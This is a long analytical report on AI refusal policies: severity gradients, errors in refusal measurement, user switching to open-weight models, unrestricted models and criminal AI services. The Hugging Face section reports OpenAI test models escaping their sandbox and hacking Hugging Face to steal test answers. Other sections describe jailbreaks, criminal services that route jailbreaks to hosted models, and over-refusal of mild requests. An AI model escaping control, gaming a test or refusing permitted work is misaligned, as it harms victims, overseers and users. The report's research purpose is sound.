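The team gave three versions of each request: one with an openly harmful purpose, one with no stated purpose and one from a supposed researcher. Models complied with 17% of the openly harmful versions and 42% of the researcher versions, although the technical content was the same. A test that attached a harmful purpose only to its severe requests could therefore show refusals rising steeply with severity in a model that responded only to the stated purpose.

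Refusals also varied by subject. The models refused roughly 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those on operational security and planning. Hadley suggests that developers built safeguards around the questions they expected.

He calls all the figures lower bounds, because a persistent user could rephrase a request or build up to it. That is reasonable for any one model, but the average does not describe what a typical user of a hosted model would get. Only four of the 27 models were closed, and two were unrestricted models that complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The pilot also had no mild requests, so we cannot tell from it whether the models that refused most would refuse mild requests just as often.

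### Disputed severity and disputed refusals

A measured gradient is reliable only if the severity labels are. The security experts who rated the demonstrations in *CyberDualEval* agreed on the exact level only about half the time. Jordan had pairs of AI models judge whether a full answer would give the user something usable, such as instructions or code, or only an explanation or opinion. One pair agreed on 92.0% of a broad set of prompts, but another agreed on only 75.9% of the prompts that models refused some of the time. Raters are likely to disagree most in the middle of the scale, where policies differ most. A tester can ask several experts to grade the prompts before the test and then check whether the gradient holds for the prompts they agree on.

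Whether a request asks for usable content or an explanation seems to strongly affect whether current models refuse it. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content as requests for explanations of the same topics, and models no longer refused 263 of them. This suggests a steep gradient, but overstates it for requests in general because he started only with requests that models had refused.

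Researchers also disagree about what counts as a refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts any answer in which the model says it will not help, even if it then helps. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts answers that look helpful but withhold the main thing the user wanted. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale, from a direct answer to a reply that blocks even related safe requests.

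The measured refusal rate can change considerably depending on which answers count as refusals. In the terrorism pilot, 57% of answers were full refusals, and another 15% opened with a refusal or warning and then gave the content anyway. Under the rule in *Which Words a Model Fears*, the refusal rate could be as high as 72%, although the opening refusal or warning made those extra answers no safer. In RefusalBench, GPT-5.4 Mini refused 27% of severe requests outright, deflected another 15%, and gave partial help with a further 21%. Its refusal rate for severe requests is 27% if the tester counts only outright refusals, 42% with deflections included, and 63% with partial help included as well.

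Nine of the 18 leading models in RefusalBench refused fewer than half of the severe requests and gave partial help with at least a tenth of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial help with 64%. Weidener and colleagues did not assess how dangerous these partial answers were, which could range from a full method with a disclaimer to harmless background. A tester therefore needs to record what an answer contains as well as its label.

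### Errors by automated judges

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so researchers use word searches or AI judges to identify refusals. Word searches take little computing power and are often accurate. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports that 63 of 67 answers flagged by a search were real refusals when checked by hand, and the other four were full answers that happened to contain a refusal phrase. But checking only the flagged answers cannot reveal refusals that the search missed. Weidener and colleagues compared their word search with their AI judges on 150 answers, and the two disagreed on four, all hedged refusals that the search had missed.

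Random errors in identifying refusals make every policy look more uniform than it is. *Which Words a Model Fears* compared seven automated judges. The best one agreed with human labels 95.1% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 97.9% of the time. That judge caught 95.9% of refusals and wrongly flagged 5.8% of other answers. With those error rates, Model A from the earlier example would appear to refuse 10% of mild requests instead of 5%, and 94% of severe ones instead of 98%, so its measured gradient would fall from 93 points to 84.

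Judges can also fail badly on one model. In the follow-up test for RefusalBench, of the answers a replacement judge read, it marked 58% as having no substance, although many were long and technical. DeepSeek R1 appeared to refuse 93% of requests when it had no system prompt, but the rate was 15% after Weidener and colleagues stopped counting answers marked this way as refusals. A person can catch this kind of mistake by reading a sample of answers from each model and severity level.

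### Missing context and unannounced changes

Most tests send each prompt in a new conversation, but real requests often come after other messages. Jordan found that Claude Opus 5 answered 29% of a set of contentious questions about institutions when he asked them directly. It answered 11% after a harmless question on the same topic, and 66% after it had refused a more extreme version of the question. Models from OpenAI and Google answered less often after refusing the more extreme version. Single-prompt tests therefore don't reliably estimate how often a model refuses in longer conversations, and the error differs between models.

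Providers can also change a policy without changing the model's name. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) repeatedly tested models on 421 social topics and found that refusals varied over time and between models, often under unpublished policies. Eight of the nine model names in Jordan's test did not refer to a fixed version, so repeating the test could measure different systems. Testers can account for such changes by keeping the prompts and judges fixed, recording the date and access route, and rerunning the test at regular intervals. Anthropic has loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filters since May, so its RefusalBench rates from that month may already be out of date.

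## Do refused users switch to other models?

Some refused users switch to other models, but nobody has measured how many. Researchers have studied whether people abandon a conversation after a refusal and whether they prefer a model that answers. The best-documented switch is Hugging Face's move to an open-weight model during the July 2026 intrusion. Surveys and usage data show that people move between models easily, but not whether they do so because of refusals.

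### What people do straight after a refusal

Simply comparing refused users with everyone else would exaggerate the effect of refusals, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever answer they get. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoided this problem by using the randomness in models' responses, which can lead the same model to refuse a request in one conversation and grant it in another. In one log, ten conversations opened with the same request for an outline of a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once.

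Kireyev compared near-identical requests in public logs of real conversations with 15 models, adjusting for the requests' content and riskiness. He checked whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply. With Koala-13B, an early open-weight chatbot, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than other users who made risky requests, but the gap shrank to about 3 points when he compared near-identical requests.

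Thirteen combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points, which means it stopped between a quarter and a half of those who would otherwise have continued. The other six showed no clear effect. The size of the effect may depend on who is asking. Refusals by GPT-4o reduced the share by 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample chosen to contain more risky requests, although the margins of error overlap.

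When users continued after a refusal, 58% of their non-empty next messages repeated or reworded the refused request. Another 20% tried a jailbreak or otherwise pressured the model, compared with 6.5% of messages after an answer. These users were trying harder to get the original answer rather than asking for something more harmful, so the figures don't show the move to worse offences that marginal deterrence is meant to prevent.

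Some refused users got an answer from the same model with almost no effort. In one log of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model reply again, and the new reply often supplied what the model had just refused. Users who can get past a refusal this easily have little reason to look for another model.

Some of the people Kireyev counts as lost may also have just opened a new conversation with the same model and tried again. In Kireyev's largest sample, 93% of conversations came from an IP address that appeared more than once. One user sent GPT-4 Turbo the same question twice in a month, and abandoned the conversation where it refused but continued the one where it answered.

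The logs don't show how many refused users switched to a competitor's model. One source was a demonstration site where visitors picked a model from a list, so switching took a couple of clicks, but the published data don't identify users. The other source distinguishes users by a scrambled form of their internet address, but its site offered only OpenAI's models. Both sites attracted enthusiasts and testers, and the conversations date from 2023 to mid-2025, when the alternatives to a hosted model were weaker than they are now.

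### Choosing between two models

LMArena, the website where people compare two models' answers, provides evidence closer to a choice between suppliers. Kireyev and Vitorino's *User preferences for large language model refusals* uses its data to estimate a discrete choice model, which infers what people value from what they choose. The data include the answers that visitors preferred, the refusals they met and the riskiness of their prompts. The researchers assume that people choose the option they value most, and look for the values that best explain the recorded choices. They can then change the refusal policies in the calculation and work out which AI models people would choose instead.

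Researchers found that proprietary models, which are mostly hosted, give better answers and hold larger market shares than open-weight models, but also refuse more. These refusals let weaker open-weight models compete for risky prompts.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a user values an answer from a hosted model at 10, an answer from an open-weight model at 7, and a refusal at 0. Neither model refuses safe prompts, but the hosted model refuses half of risky prompts and the open-weight model refuses a tenth.

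| Prompts and refusal policy | Average value, hosted model | Average value, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts | 10 | 7 |
| Risky prompts, each model's own policy | 5 | 6.3 |
| Risky prompts, both refuse half | 5 | 3.5 |
| Risky prompts, both refuse a tenth | 9 | 6.3 |

The open-weight model is the better choice only in the second row. Kireyev and Vitorino simulated a rule that gives every model the same refusal policy, and concluded that it could concentrate the market further in favour of proprietary models. The last two rows of the example show the same result: once both models refuse equally often, the better one wins, whether the shared policy is strict or lenient. (One policy for all suppliers is not the same as uniform refusal by a single supplier.)

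A strict rule of this kind would be hard to enforce, because anyone who has an open-weight model's parameters can remove its refusals. But a hosted provider can win the risky prompts back on its own by refusing less. In the example, it does so if it refuses fewer than 37% of them, because its average value then rises above 6.3. Whether it should depends on which risky prompts it answers, and dividing prompts into safe and risky doesn't separate the mild ones from the severe ones.

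### Which refusals people resent

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) reports the raw results of 49,938 such comparisons from the same website, then called Chatbot Arena. In each, a visitor entered a single prompt, saw two answers, and chose one or declared a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program that sorted the rest, separating refusals on ethical grounds from technical ones, such as a model's statement that it has no access to current prices.

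| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal, all prompts | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Ethical refusal, prompt not flagged as unsafe | 7% | 55% | 38% |
| Ethical refusal, prompt flagged as illicit | 15% | 34% | 51% |

An ethical refusal won only 4% of the time against an ordinary answer. Visitors objected much less to answers that came with a warning, which won 27% of the time against ordinary answers. Their overall win rate was higher, at 38%, because some of their opponents were refusals.

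About 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal were ones OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of these prompts won 7% of the time, compared with 15% for prompts about illicit activity and 17% for hateful prompts, though the last figure rests on only 41 refusals. Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when they can see a good reason for it.

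Some of this apparent acceptance may come from cases where both models refused. Two models are more likely to refuse the same prompt when it is plainly illicit, and a visitor who gets two refusals has little reason to prefer either. This would explain why most of the drop in losses on illicit prompts was offset by a rise in ties. The rise in wins is better evidence of acceptance, but a refusal can also win by being more polite than another refusal. Refusals of violent and sexual prompts won only 5% of the time, so a safety flag alone doesn't make people more accepting of refusals.

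If people resent a refusal more when the request is mild, a graded response would remove many of the refusals most likely to drive them away. But Pasch's data can't show whether refused users leave, because visitors can vote for the other model without opening an account, installing anything or putting up with that model's weaknesses on their next task.

Suppose someone makes 100 requests a month, all mild, and an answer is worth 10 from the hosted model and 7 from the open-weight model, as before. The hosted model refuses two of the requests and the open-weight model refuses none. This person would vote against the hosted model twice, but would be wrong to leave it altogether, because using only the hosted model is worth 980 and using only the open-weight model is worth 700. The best option is to keep the hosted model and send the two refused requests to the open-weight model, which is worth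 994 in total if the second model takes no effort to set up.

Displacement may therefore often involve single requests instead of whole users. This person would move only 2% of their requests out of the provider's view and would remain a customer, so a count of closed accounts would not detect the move. But they would now have a second model ready to use, and could send it any later severe request without further effort.

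### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines. The attacker, a system of AI agents, took thousands of separate actions over a weekend, collecting login credentials and moving into several internal groups of computers. It reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that it had tampered with public models or datasets.

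The security team wanted AI agents to analyze the full attack log of more than 17,000 events. This is the second request on the ladder described earlier. The team needed to reconstruct the order of events, find out which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face, these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

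The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Hugging Face says the switch also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company. In this case, the refusal caused the switch. Privacy could have been reason enough to use an open-weight model from the start, but the team had been willing to send the log to hosted models.

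The effect may outlast the incident. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test a self-hosted model before an incident, both to avoid refusals and to keep data in house. A team that follows this advice may not send its next log to a hosted model, even if the provider has loosened its filters by then. The company added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing feedback with the providers.

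Others were more critical. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". He also complained that a hosted provider might flag a defender's account during an attack. His company's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the safeguards had harmed defence and made American models less competitive.

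Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a set of hacking problems, with the models' refusals reduced and the company's usual filters off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that was supposed to limit their internet access, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's supplier and worked with Hugging Face on the aftermath.

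Before OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face had contrasted its own blocked investigation with the freedom of an attacker who was bound by no usage policy and might have used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted one. In fact, no malicious user had looked for a model without refusals, so the incident offers no evidence about which models attackers turn to.

Hugging Face is also an unusual customer, because it works with open-weight models every day and had the staff and hardware to run a large one at short notice. A small firm under attack might have done the work by hand or not at all. Willison had a more ordinary experience when he asked Claude Fable 5 to proofread his article about the incident. It switched him to a less capable model from the same provider.

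### Price, privacy and control

People have many reasons to use open-weight models apart from refusals. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for people who run models on their own computers. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and closely analysed 134 of the most discussed posts, along with 2,270 comments.

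Some members wanted control over the model. One complained that a provider's unannounced update had broken a working system, which cannot happen with a downloaded copy. Others wanted privacy, including a member whose work in therapy required keeping patients' data on local machines. Cost mattered too. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 on the cheapest hosted service.

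Refusals were another motive. Members called the safety filters of commercial models "paternalistic" and shared versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed. The uses Lee and colleagues mention are horror stories and erotic role play, which fits the idea that people with fairly mild requests leave because of refusals. But the study is qualitative and doesn't estimate how many members left for this reason. It also covers only people who had already started using open-weight models, so it can't show what share of refused users switch to them.

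The same discussions show what kept people on hosted models. Members complained of difficult installation, weaker performance (especially in languages other than English) and the price of hardware. One estimated that a new Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's models. Some of these obstacles have become smaller since the study ended in January 2025, as open-weight models have improved and more companies have offered to host them.

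A broader survey also points to price and privacy as reasons people choose one AI assistant over another. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Each respondent made six choices between hypothetical subscriptions that differed in price, advertising, whether conversations were used for training, and whether employees might read them. Price was the main reason for 38% of choices and the absence of human review for 29%. Respondents would pay an estimated $11.20 a month to keep people from reading their conversations, and $15.24 when the task was highly sensitive.

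The survey did not include refusals among the features, so it doesn't show how much they matter compared with price or privacy. Its result on human review is still relevant to refusal policy, because a provider that grants more mild requests may rely more on monitoring to catch misuse, and monitoring sometimes involves employees reading conversations. Some people who would have stayed for the extra help might then leave because of the monitoring. The $11.20 figure comes from hypothetical choices, so it is better evidence that people dislike human review than of how much they would pay to avoid it.

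Why users switch matters more for judging a refusal policy than how many do. Granting mild requests won't keep a company that wants lower prices or a clinic that must hold its records in house. If refused users are a small minority of those who move to open-weight models, even a well-designed graded response would have little visible effect on total use of those models.

### How often people already use several models

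Many people don't have to switch after a refusal because they already use more than one assistant. In Zou's survey, four in five users had tried a second assistant and about 43% used different ones for different tasks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a smaller survey, found that 82.4% of 170 active users used at least two models. It also found that most people who had moved to a rival assistant came from ChatGPT.

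Most of these alternatives are also restricted. All eight services in Zou's survey are consumer assistants whose companies can filter requests and keep logs. DeepSeek, which also releases open-weight models, was the main assistant for only 0.6% of users. A typical consumer refused by ChatGPT may therefore try the same question in Gemini or Claude. This displacement takes the user to another model that will not grant every request, and whose provider can see what they ask.

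Developers can switch even more easily. OpenRouter gives customers access to hundreds of models, both closed and open-weight, through a single connection. A customer can change models by editing one string of text, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out. By October 2026, OpenRouter was handling 164 trillion tokens a week, up from 12 billion in February 2024. About half of the traffic it classifies by purpose was programming.

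Users don't always switch models much, even when switching is easy. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that a growing share of firms used several models but that most still concentrated on one. They suggest that firms were experimenting with other models more than relying on them. They also provisionally estimated that a 10% price rise reduces use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. No one has published a comparable figure for a 10% rise in refusals, which a provider would need to predict the effect of a stricter policy.

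Usage totals can't show how many refused users switch to another model. *State of AI* (2026) analysed OpenRouter records of billions of requests over about two years. Each record includes the time, the model, the number of tokens and whether the customer cancelled the request. The paper warns that usage patterns also reflect which models are available, what they cost and what users prefer. If use of an open-weight model rises in the week a hosted provider tightens its filters, the cause could be a price cut or a new release.

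One model can also gain users without another losing them. Every major AI assistant launch that researchers tracked coincided with growth across the whole market, although they had expected new assistants to take users from existing ones (Smith School, University of Maryland, 2026). Rising use of open-weight models could likewise come from new users and new tasks, with no one leaving a hosted model.

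### The missing study

No published study follows the same users across models before and after a refusal. Such a study would need a comparison group, because many people use several models anyway. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 people whose request a hosted model refused and 1,000 whose near-identical request it answered. Over the next week, 480 people in the first group and 430 in the second use another model. The refusals account for about 50 of the first group's 480 switches, and the other 430 would have happened without them.

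The researchers would then have to compare what the two groups asked for. If 12 people in the refused group and 10 in the other group made a severe request to any model during the week, refusals would account for at most two extra people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because severe requests are rare, the study would need far more than 2,000 people. It would also have to record how severe the original request was, since refusing to provide an attack tool could have a quite different effect from refusing to explain one command.

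A service like OpenRouter could run part of this study because one account can send requests to both hosted and open-weight models. It would need to record which answers were refusals and how severe each request was, since timing and token counts don't show either. It would still miss anyone who downloaded a model and ran it on their own computer. To find those people, researchers would need volunteers who let them record all their AI use, and people planning an attack would be unlikely to volunteer.

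Kireyev's method relies on chance refusals, so it would not work everywhere. It failed for Llama 2 13B, which refused 68% of risky requests so predictably that too few similar requests received an answer. Filters that block the same material every time would cause the same problem, and filters account for nearly all refusals in cybersecurity. Researchers could instead use a sudden change of policy, such as when Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85%. They could compare users the filter had often blocked with similar users it had rarely blocked, and see whether the often-blocked users returned to the hosted model, kept using another one, or used both.

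## What models without safeguards are used for

Nobody has followed refused users from one model to another, so researchers have instead studied what people do with models that refuse almost nothing. If refusals push dangerous activity towards these unrestricted models, it should show up there. Some of it does, but a lot stays on hosted models, and many attackers use both.

Whether dangerous activity is concentrated in unrestricted models depends on whether one measures the share of users involved or the number. Suppose that 0.1% of a hosted model's 10 million users do something dangerous with it, and that 25% of an unrestricted model's 20,000 users do. The unrestricted model has the higher share, but it has 5,000 dangerous users and the hosted model has 10,000. Most published figures are shares, which cannot show where most of the harm comes from.

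### What people build on unrestricted models

The most recent survey is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026). The company searched Hugging Face for anything published between January 2024 and early March 2026 that looked like an unrestricted model. It found 17,727 candidates and had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort them. After discarding about 30% as irrelevant, it was left with 3,471 original models and 8,164 repackaged copies, along with some merged models and datasets. Most of the copies are compressed versions that run on an ordinary computer.

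The company then searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an unrestricted model. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools, and 16% were document-processing programs. Another 92 were for erotic role play or stories, and nine generated malware.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. It classed none as harmless because it considered the choice of a model without safeguards deliberate, so even a program that summarises documents is ambiguous at best. The malicious group includes hacking, fraud, malware and content that exploits the lack of safeguards, so the severity of its contents varies widely.

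An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found far fewer malicious applications. It identified 229 GitHub applications built on unrestricted models. Two security professionals read through them over seven days and judged that most had benign purposes. They flagged only 14 (6%) as malicious, all for erotic role play or storytelling.

The two studies searched in different ways and at different times, so both figures could be right. But 10a Labs labeled its 1,643 applications with a single pass of an AI classifier and did not check the labels against human ones. If only 6% of the applications (about 99) were malicious, a classifier that caught all of them and wrongly flagged a fifth of the rest would flag about 408 in total, almost exactly the published number. Nobody has measured the classifier's error rate, so the 25% is a rough estimate.

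The survey also covers only public code. Criminals have good reason to keep their tools private, and a private tool would not appear in either study.

### Growth followed ease of set-up

Programmers published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Production of original unrestricted models rose from about 89 a month to 338 after a new tool automated the work in November 2025. Publication of the applications had sped up months earlier, so a larger supply of models does not explain the timing.

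10a Labs links the growth to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model on the user's own computer with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while those for 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. One family of models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama offers it by default.

The models had always been free, so the main obstacle to switching for these programmers was the effort of getting one to work. Use rose when that effort fell, as the switching model predicts for people whose interest had been slightly too weak to justify the trouble. A provider that judged its refusals as if unrestricted models were still as hard to set up as in 2024 would overestimate how many refused users give up.

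Other changes in 2025 could have produced the same pattern. Open-weight models improved, and AI assistants made it quicker to write any application. Comparing it with the trend for applications built on ordinary open-weight models would help separate these causes. If those applications grew just as fast, the pattern would have little to do with safeguards.

Some users can get an unrestricted model without any set-up. Venice.ai, a commercial service described by 10a Labs, sells access to one for 20 cents per million input tokens. It also offers mainstream models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so customers can switch from a restricted model to an unrestricted one without opening another account.

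It would be difficult to make switching harder again by deleting models. Developers have repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, so copies survive when a site removes the original. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies, which makes them a more promising target than the thousand or so people who publish originals. But one of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs reports that the account's models persist in other people's copies.

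### Criminal services and the models behind them

Criminals were selling AI services before good unrestricted models existed. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied 212 malicious services and projects from 2023. Some ran on unrestricted models, but others attached a jailbreak to requests and sent them to hosted models. The study collected 182 jailbreaks aimed at five public services and found that criminals targeted OpenAI more often than any other company.

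Some of the trade was fraud. The researchers paid for three advertised services, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, but never received access to any of them. WormGPT still earned more than $28,000 in two months. An advertisement for a criminal AI service is therefore weak evidence that anyone is using one.

By 2025 more of the discussion concerned models that people could run themselves. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 32 listings on three underground forums that mentioned unrestricted models by name. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a free replacement for services like WormGPT. This is displacement from one criminal supplier to another, and it isn't evidence about people whom a hosted model had refused. Axios reported in *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that by July 2026 underground markets were selling both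 jailbroken and custom models.

Of 52 websites in the 2025 study that offered unrestricted models, 71% also let users choose a closed model or one with its safeguards intact. Erotic role play was the most common service, offered by 37 sites, while ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site with over 14,000 active users reserved GPT-4 and other more powerful models for higher-paying members, so some customers paid extra for models that refuse more.

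Erotic role play is not always mild. Researchers and journalists found prompts involving child sexual abuse on that same site. A count by type of service would group those prompts with fiction about consenting adults.

### What attackers' computers reveal

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which describes a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributes the attackers' low costs largely to ready-made attack programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

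An attacker who loses an account with a hosted provider can buy access to the same model from a reseller instead of moving to an open-weight one. The NCSC does not estimate how many attackers take each route. It says the attack programs give a typical attacker more speed and scale at a lower price, but no new capability.

There is better information about which models attackers choose for one of those programs, ARTEX. It has no model of its own, and its users can connect it to Claude and GPT or to open-weight models. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) found that Chinese models were the most common on servers that attackers controlled, with DeepSeek's well ahead. It attributes this to the models being capable and cheap, and to their showing no observable safeguards when users described the work as security testing.

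This is the closest thing to official evidence that safeguards affect attackers' choice of model. But a low price alone might explain their choice. The attackers also did not need a strictly unrestricted model, because the ordinary DeepSeek models did what they asked.

Other attackers keep using hosted models. The security company CrowdStrike examined servers that four hacking groups had left open to the internet and found that the groups had largely used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models (Bot Mutiny, *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models*, 2026). These groups got around the safeguards, so they had less need to leave hosted models. A fifth group, which CrowdStrike tracked in October, relied mainly on DeepSeek and a commercial model that the company could not identify (Trent, *ARTEX at Scale*, 2026).

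Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed prompt logs that Cisco Talos obtained from attackers' own machines. The attackers were using hosted tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. The study examined misuse of cloud-based AI, so it can't show how many attackers used local models instead.

These records come from people who left servers exposed or otherwise let investigators in, and more careful attackers may choose different models. None of the records includes what the attackers asked for before they chose a model. They could have moved to DeepSeek because Claude refused a request for an attack tool, which a model with graded responses would also refuse, or because Claude refused a mild request. Only the second reason would support the concern about uniform refusal.

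### What providers' logs reveal

Providers report a great deal of misuse. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 malicious networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Only one case in Anthropic's September report involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, the company's most capable. Stronger safeguards may explain this, but those models were also available for only part of the period.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to write malware. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail on record to analyse them, so the percentage does not apply to all banned users or to Claude users in general.

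Logging makes misuse of hosted models much easier to find. Suppose 200 people misuse a hosted model and 1,000 misuse a downloaded one. If the provider catches half of the first group and investigators find one in fifty of the second, the public record will contain 100 hosted cases and 20 others. Misuse will appear five times as common on the hosted model, even though five times as many people misused the downloaded one.

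Mishcon de Reya also warns that skilled attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid monitoring. The threat reports show that a lot of misuse still happens on hosted models despite their refusals, but they don't measure how much happens elsewhere.

In November 2025, Google's threat analysts described malware that uses AI models. An experimental program called PROMPTFLUX prompted Google's hosted Gemini model to rewrite the program's code. Russian military hackers used another program, PROMPTSTEAL, in Ukraine. It obtained commands from an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's servers, where the company could in principle see the requests.

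### Image models and the Grok episode

The evidence that severe misuse is concentrated on open models is stronger for images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, reported in October 2023 that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month, though not all were criminal. Offenders were mainly using image models that anyone could download and run offline, where no company could detect them. In 2025 the IWF found 3,440 AI-generated videos of abuse, up from 13 the year before.

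Mainstream image services refused to produce this material, which may have led offenders to open models. But offenders also had other reasons to use open models, which they could customise and run in private. Refusals of mild requests probably played little part. These offenders are committed, and any graded policy would also refuse their requests.

A permissive mainstream service can be misused on a large scale. In January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women and girls so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first limited image generation to paying customers, then said it would block such edits of real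 people for everyone.

The estimate includes images of people in swimwear and does not separate images made without consent from the rest. Even so, many of these users had apparently not bothered to seek out software for making fake nude images, which had been available for years, so they fit the description of opportunistic users. The public setting probably added to the number, because people could post the images in reply to the woman they were targeting.

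The episode is a reason to keep refusing severe requests on hosted models, even when anyone can download an alternative. It also gives some support to the premise that there are many opportunistic users, which the argument against uniform refusal depends on. But it is not evidence that refusing mild requests would have sent those users elsewhere.

One case from the same month raises a problem for graded responses. The IWF found sexualised images of girls on a dark-web forum, where users claimed to have made them with Grok. According to the charity, one user had then put such an image into another company's AI tool to make far more serious material. The milder output was a means of producing the severe one, like Katyal's burglary tools, rather than a substitute for it.

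### Why a rising malicious share can accompany less misuse

If a high share of the use of unrestricted models is malicious, that may be only because harmless users have stayed away. In an invented example, a hosted provider refuses about half of mild requests at first and considers refusing either more or fewer of them.

| Mild requests refused by the hosted model | Harmless users of the unrestricted model | Dangerous users of the unrestricted model | Dangerous share there | Dangerous users who succeed on the hosted model | All dangerous users |
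|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About half | 900 | 100 | 10% | 20 | 120 |
| Almost none | 90 | 60 | 40% | 30 | 90 |
| Almost all | 3,800 | 200 | 5% | 10 | 210 |

If the provider grants almost all mild requests, most harmless users and some dangerous ones return from the unrestricted model. The dangerous share of that model's users rises from 10% to 40%, although the total number of dangerous users there falls by a quarter. If the provider refuses almost all mild requests, the share halves but the total rises by 75%. Choosing the policy with the lowest share would therefore mean choosing the worst one, because it leaves the largest number of dangerous users on the unrestricted model.

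The totals have to cover both models. Under the most lenient policy, ten more people succeed on the hosted model, so a provider that looked only at its own logs would conclude that leniency had increased misuse. Under the strictest policy, the same provider would see misuse fall by half.

Counting applications instead of users adds another error. The 1,643 applications in the survey by 10a Labs have a total of about 11,600 stars, which are bookmarks left by other GitHub users. Applications built on one publisher's models make up 7% of the total but have 37% of the stars. Many of the others may have no users except their author. But 110 connect to the messaging service Telegram, where a single application can serve many people who would never install a model themselves. If a quarter of applications are malicious, the malicious share of use could therefore be far higher or far lower.

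Download counts are weak evidence of what models without safeguards are used for. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that one such model, Mistral 7B, had over 19 million downloads. But Mistral 7B is a general-purpose model that its developer released without moderation, and programmers have built many kinds of ordinary products on it.

Tests of what models will answer are even less direct evidence of how people use them. *The Safety Divide*, by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models with ten prompts. When asked for the synagogues in an Ohio city and the nearest gun shops, the models gave responses that the researchers counted as harmful 44% of the time, though the addresses were often wrong. Like the CTC Sentinel pilot on terrorism, this test measures what an attacker could get, not how many people ask.

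Trends in the number of malicious applications would be more useful than a single share, because the number can grow while the share stays the same. If a quarter of new applications were malicious throughout the period 10a Labs studied, the number of new malicious applications would have risen from about 8 a month in mid-2024 to between 35 and 47 a month in late 2025.

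## Designing and testing responses that rise with severity

A provider that wants its restrictions to rise with severity can work through four steps:

1. Rank the requests on a subject by expected harm, counting only the harm that the model's help would add to what people can already get.
2. Choose the few requests to refuse for everyone, including those the law requires it to refuse.
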